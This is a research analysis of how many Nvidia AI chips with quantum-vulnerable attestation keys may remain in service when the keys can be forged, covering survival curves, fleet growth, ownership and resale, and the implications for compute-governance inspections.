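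We use typical chip lives of three, six and nine years. Three is roughly what critics of the hyperscalers' accounting propose, six is the longest depreciation schedule the hyperscalers use, and nine is close to how long after launch Microsoft and Google kept renting out older GPUs. For the date when keys can be forged, we use 2029, 2032 and 2035. The quantum-computing evidence suggests an early date of 2030 and a middle date of 2035, so our range starts slightly before the early date and ends at the middle one.

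We also need the year Nvidia ships its last vulnerable chip. It could be 2026 only if Rubin signs its attestations with a post-quantum algorithm and Nvidia stops selling Blackwells almost immediately. That is unlikely, because Nvidia was still shipping Hoppers in November 2026, four years after the first H100s. A last shipment in 2028 is more plausible, and it could be later.

For example, take a typical life of six years, a last shipment in 2026 and forgery in 2032. The four cohorts are then nine, eight, seven and six years old, and the number of survivors in millions is

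V(2032) = 1 × 0.10 + 3 × 0.19 + 4 × 0.33 + 6 × 0.50 ≈ 5.0.

The same calculation gives the rest of the table.

| Last vulnerable shipment | Forgery date | Three-year life | Six-year life | Nine-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 (14 million shipped in all) | 2029 | 3.9 million | 11.3 million | 13.1 million |
| 2026 | 2032 | 24,000 | 5.0 million | 10.1 million |
| 2026 | 2035 | None | 0.8 million | 5.6 million |
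| 2028 (36.5 million shipped in all) | 2029 | 24.4 million | 33.5 million | 35.5 million |
| 2028 | 2032 | 3.0 million | 22.0 million | 30.8 million |
| 2028 | 2035 | 2,000 | 7.0 million | 20.9 million |

For scale, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had computing capacity equal to about 100,000 H100s at peak specification at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. In 14 of the 18 scenarios, more than 1.7 million vulnerable chips survive, and most of them are more powerful than an H100. The number falls below 100,000 in only three scenarios, all of which assume a three-year life.

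Even those three depend on the shape of the survival curve. The next table keeps the typical life at six years and the last shipment in 2026 but varies how retirements are spread over time.

| How chips leave service | 2029 | 2032 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at exactly six years | 13.0 million | None | None |
| Mostly within a few years of age six, as above | 11.3 million | 5.0 million | 0.8 million |
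| At a constant 11% a year | 8.9 million | 6.3 million | 4.5 million |

If chips retire at a constant rate, more leave early, but nearly six times as many are still running in 2035. With a three-year life, this pattern would leave 1.4 million chips in 2035, where the main table has none. The real curve probably combines the two patterns, with a steep drop when the big clouds withdraw a model and a tail of chips that went to other owners. Knowing when half of the chips retire is therefore not enough, because the attrition hypothesis depends mostly on what happens to the last tenth, for which there is the least evidence.

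Delays in installing chips also matter a little. About 20 million H100-equivalents of all makes had been sold by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million were running, depending on whether installation takes two quarters or one. CoreWeave gave its installation time as about three months in May 2025 and "within weeks" later that year. A chip that starts running six months late will probably also retire later. If this were true of every chip, the number still running in 2032 would rise from 5.0 million to 6.1 million.

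### Why growth works against attrition

When shipments are growing, a large share of all the chips ever shipped is new. Suppose that shipments grow g-fold each year and the newest cohort has N chips. The cohort before it has N/g chips, the one before that has N/g², and so on. Adding them all up gives

N × (1 + 1/g + 1/g² + …) = N / (1 − 1/g),

so the newest cohort's share of the total is 1 − 1/g. If shipments double every year, half of all the chips ever shipped are from the latest year. At 50% growth, the share is a third. In our model, the 2028 cohort is 37% of the total, slightly more than a third because the count starts only in 2022.

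We therefore can't infer much from the retirement of early H100s about when vulnerable chips will be gone. Scrapping every Hopper and Blackwell shipped through 2025 would remove only 8 million of the 36.5 million chips shipped by the end of 2028. We should instead count from the last shipment of vulnerable chips. On our survival curve, 90% of a cohort is gone after about 1.5 times its typical life, and 99% after about 1.9 times.

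| Typical life | 90% of the 2028 cohort gone | 99% of the 2028 cohort gone |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2032 | 2034 |
| 6 years | 2037 | 2039 |
| 9 years | 2041 | 2045 |

Ending vulnerable shipments early is about as effective as a large cut in how long chips last. If chips typically last six years and vulnerable ones ship through 2028, 22.0 million would still be running in 2032. Halving the typical life to three years would reduce this to 3.0 million. Keeping the six-year life but ending the shipments in 2026 would reduce it to 5.0 million. Manufacturers can choose when to change their keys, but they don't control how long customers keep their chips.

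The faster shipments grow, the more vulnerable chips a late change leaves in service. If shipments doubled every year after 2025, Nvidia would ship 32 million chips in 2028 instead of 13.5 million, and about 43 million vulnerable chips would still be running in 2032, again assuming a six-year life. If growth stopped after 2026 and Nvidia shipped 6 million a year, the figure would be about 14 million. That is still a lot, because even steady shipments would add 12 million vulnerable chips in 2027 and 2028.

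### A small share can still be millions of chips

But growth also shrinks the old chips' share of the world's computing capacity. Total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. After three more years at that rate, the total would be about 36 times as large (3.3³), and today's chips would make up less than 3% of it even if none had retired.

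That growth may already be slowing. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, total capacity will eventually grow at the same rate. At 2.5-fold a year, total capacity would grow from the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 to about 12 billion by the end of 2032, so growth will almost certainly slow further before then.

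Money is one limit on how fast computing capacity can grow. Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of the world's economic output, and said this spending might not keep growing rapidly. AI chips have historically delivered about 30% more computing per dollar each year, so if spending stayed flat, the capacity added each year would grow by only about 30% annually.

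The table shows what share of capacity today's chips would make up if none retired. The last row assumes that two-thirds of today's capacity was added in the past year. That was true at the end of 2025, because capacity had tripled over the year.

| Growth in computing capacity | Share after 3 years | Share after 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| Total grows 3.3-fold a year | 2.8% | 0.08% |
| Total grows 2.5-fold a year | 6.4% | 0.4% |
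| Spending stays flat | 22% | 8% |

The old chips' share of useful work could fall faster than this, because an H100-equivalent measures only peak calculation speed. Jason Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. After a year like that, the chips from the start of the year would have 38% of the computing capacity but only 22% of the capacity for running agents.

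None of this reduces the number of old chips. All 14 million vulnerable chips shipped through 2026 could still be running in 2029 while making up only a few percent of the world's capacity, so a small share of capacity would not show that most of them had been retired.

Whether the number of vulnerable chips or their share of the world's computing capacity matters more depends on what attestation is for. The number matters more if an agreement forbids training any model with more than a fixed amount of computing. A million H100s can do the same calculations in 2032 as in 2026, and better algorithms may let them train a more capable model. If the aim is to stop one country from secretly overtaking the others, the share matters more, because a cheater with 1% of the world's capacity would struggle to catch up. A small share also reassures customers who only want to verify the hardware they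 rent, since most of them will be renting newer chips.

### What outsiders can infer from a growing fleet

Retirements are hard to see in a growing fleet because more of its chips are new. Zeoli calculates that in a fleet growing 50% a year, 61% of GPUs are no more than two years old and the average age is under two years. In a fleet that isn't growing, those figures would be 33% and three years. His numbers match a simple model in which every GPU retires at exactly six years old.

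In the same model, the oldest of the six cohorts makes up 17% of a fleet that isn't growing, but only 5% of one growing 50% a year. The growing fleet therefore loses 5% of its chips each year, even though every chip retires after six years. An outsider who saw that rate and assumed it was the same for chips of all ages would estimate an average life of about 20 years.

Companies rarely publish even this much. In November 2026, Rajgopal reconstructed Meta's fleet of AI chips from public data to see how much an outsider could learn, and published his assumptions in a spreadsheet. He chose Meta partly because it had disclosed more about its chip counts than its rivals had, but its public figures still leave a lot to guesswork.

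In January 2024, Meta planned to buy 340,000 Hoppers that year and to end it with the equivalent of 600,000 H100s. The other 260,000 H100-equivalents could have been 260,000 H100s, or roughly 800,000 A100s, which have about a third of an H100's computing capacity on Epoch AI's measure. H100s are vulnerable, but A100s don't have this kind of attestation key, so the plan could have meant anywhere from 340,000 to 600,000 vulnerable chips.

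Other estimates narrow this range but are uncertain. In 2024, the technology news site The Next Platform estimated that Meta's H100 purchases in 2023 and 2024 might be enough for twenty clusters of 24,576 GPUs each, or about 490,000 in total, but acknowledged "a lot of guessing". Meta never confirmed that it carried out its plan, and the research firm Omdia estimated that Meta bought only 224,000 Hopper GPUs in 2024.

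The figures for 2025 are even further apart. In *AI Infra at Meta*, a talk from August 2025, a Meta researcher put the company's Nvidia fleet at more than 600,000 H100-equivalents, with no breakdown by model or age (Bland, 2025). Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned 2.3 million by the end of that year, counting chips it had not yet installed. Meta is unlikely to have nearly quadrupled its fleet in four months, so the figure in the talk was probably an old one. It matches Meta's target for the end of 2024.

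Errors this large would hide retirements. If Meta had scrapped 100,000 A100s in 2025, its fleet would have shrunk by about 32,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.4% of Epoch AI's estimate. Outsiders also can't easily predict when Meta will retire its chips. As Rajgopal explains, that decision depends on what a chip is worth inside the company, for example in ranking ads, which outsiders can't see.

Some fleet estimates assume that old chips stay in service. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* infers which chips OpenAI uses from its total power capacity. It assumes that each year's additions match Nvidia's sales mix for that year and that earlier chips remain in the fleet for several years. Assuming that chips remain is reasonable for a company that mostly rents them on long contracts, but the resulting estimate isn't evidence that chips last that long.

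### Who would hold the survivors?

Today, most AI chips belong to a few companies that an inspector could easily find. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter.

The hyperscalers' share of vulnerable chips is probably lower than 71%, because that figure includes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, nearly all of which belong to the companies that designed them. Nvidia has a wider range of customers. In 2025, Microsoft accounted for about 21% of its data-center revenue, Meta for 13%, Amazon and Google for 9% each, and Oracle for 7% to 8%. Together they accounted for a little under 60%. If they received the same share of the 8 million vulnerable chips shipped through 2025, about 3.3 million went to other buyers.

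Some of those buyers are hard to identify. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* puts a significant minority of the world's capacity in a category called "Other", and its figures for China leave out smuggled chips. It lists each chip under its owner, even when another company rents it, and some data centers have several owners. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the capacity delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. The remaining 18% or so is spread across other countries, so an inspection program would need the cooperation of many governments.

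Resale will make the chips that are still running harder to trace. Suppose the hyperscalers buy 8 million of the 14 million vulnerable chips shipped through 2026, and after eight years they still run 10% of them, have sold 20% in working order and have scrapped the rest. Suppose also that the second-hand buyers keep all their chips running and the other original owners still run 30% of theirs. These percentages are invented.

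| Owner | Chips still running | Share of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | 0.8 million | 19% |
| Buyers of the hyperscalers' old chips | 1.6 million | 38% |
| Other original owners | 1.8 million | 43% |

The hyperscalers bought 57% of these chips but hold only 19% of those still running. Retirement has removed most of the chips that were easy to find, leaving a smaller number whose owners are harder to find.

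Better records of chip sales could help. Vincent (2026), in *AI’s GPU Refresh Cycle Is Becoming a Stranded-Capital Problem*, covers a talk in which Linda Li of Re-Teck argued that before deploying AI hardware, operators should plan what will happen to it after its first use. She was concerned about wasted capital, but an operator that planned this far ahead could also record which chips it sold and to whom. A record of the first sale would not be enough, because the buyer could resell the chip.

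Owners who want to evade checks may also keep vulnerable chips that an ordinary business would scrap, and may buy more from others. Forged reports could hide forbidden software on these chips, but not on newer ones with post-quantum keys.

The survival curve does not apply to would-be evaders, whose chips leave service only when they break. In the scenario with a three-year life, a last shipment in 2026 and forgery in 2032, only 24,000 chips survive under the curve. If would-be evaders held 1% of the 14 million chips shipped and lost 0.8% of them a year to breakage, the rate for Delta's H100s, they would still have about 130,000. That is over five times as many as all the other owners combined, and more computing capacity than OpenAI had at the end of 2023.

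The chips might cost very little by then. The V100 sold for about $60 in March 2026, nearly nine years after its launch. If H100s became that cheap, 130,000 of them would cost about $8 million.

Running them would be harder to hide than buying them. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a data center uses roughly twice as much power as its AI chips alone. At full load, 130,000 H100s would need about 180 megawatts. Satellite images or electricity records could reveal a site of that size, but the owner could split the chips among several ordinary data centers, similar to those where honest owners might be running the same old chip models.
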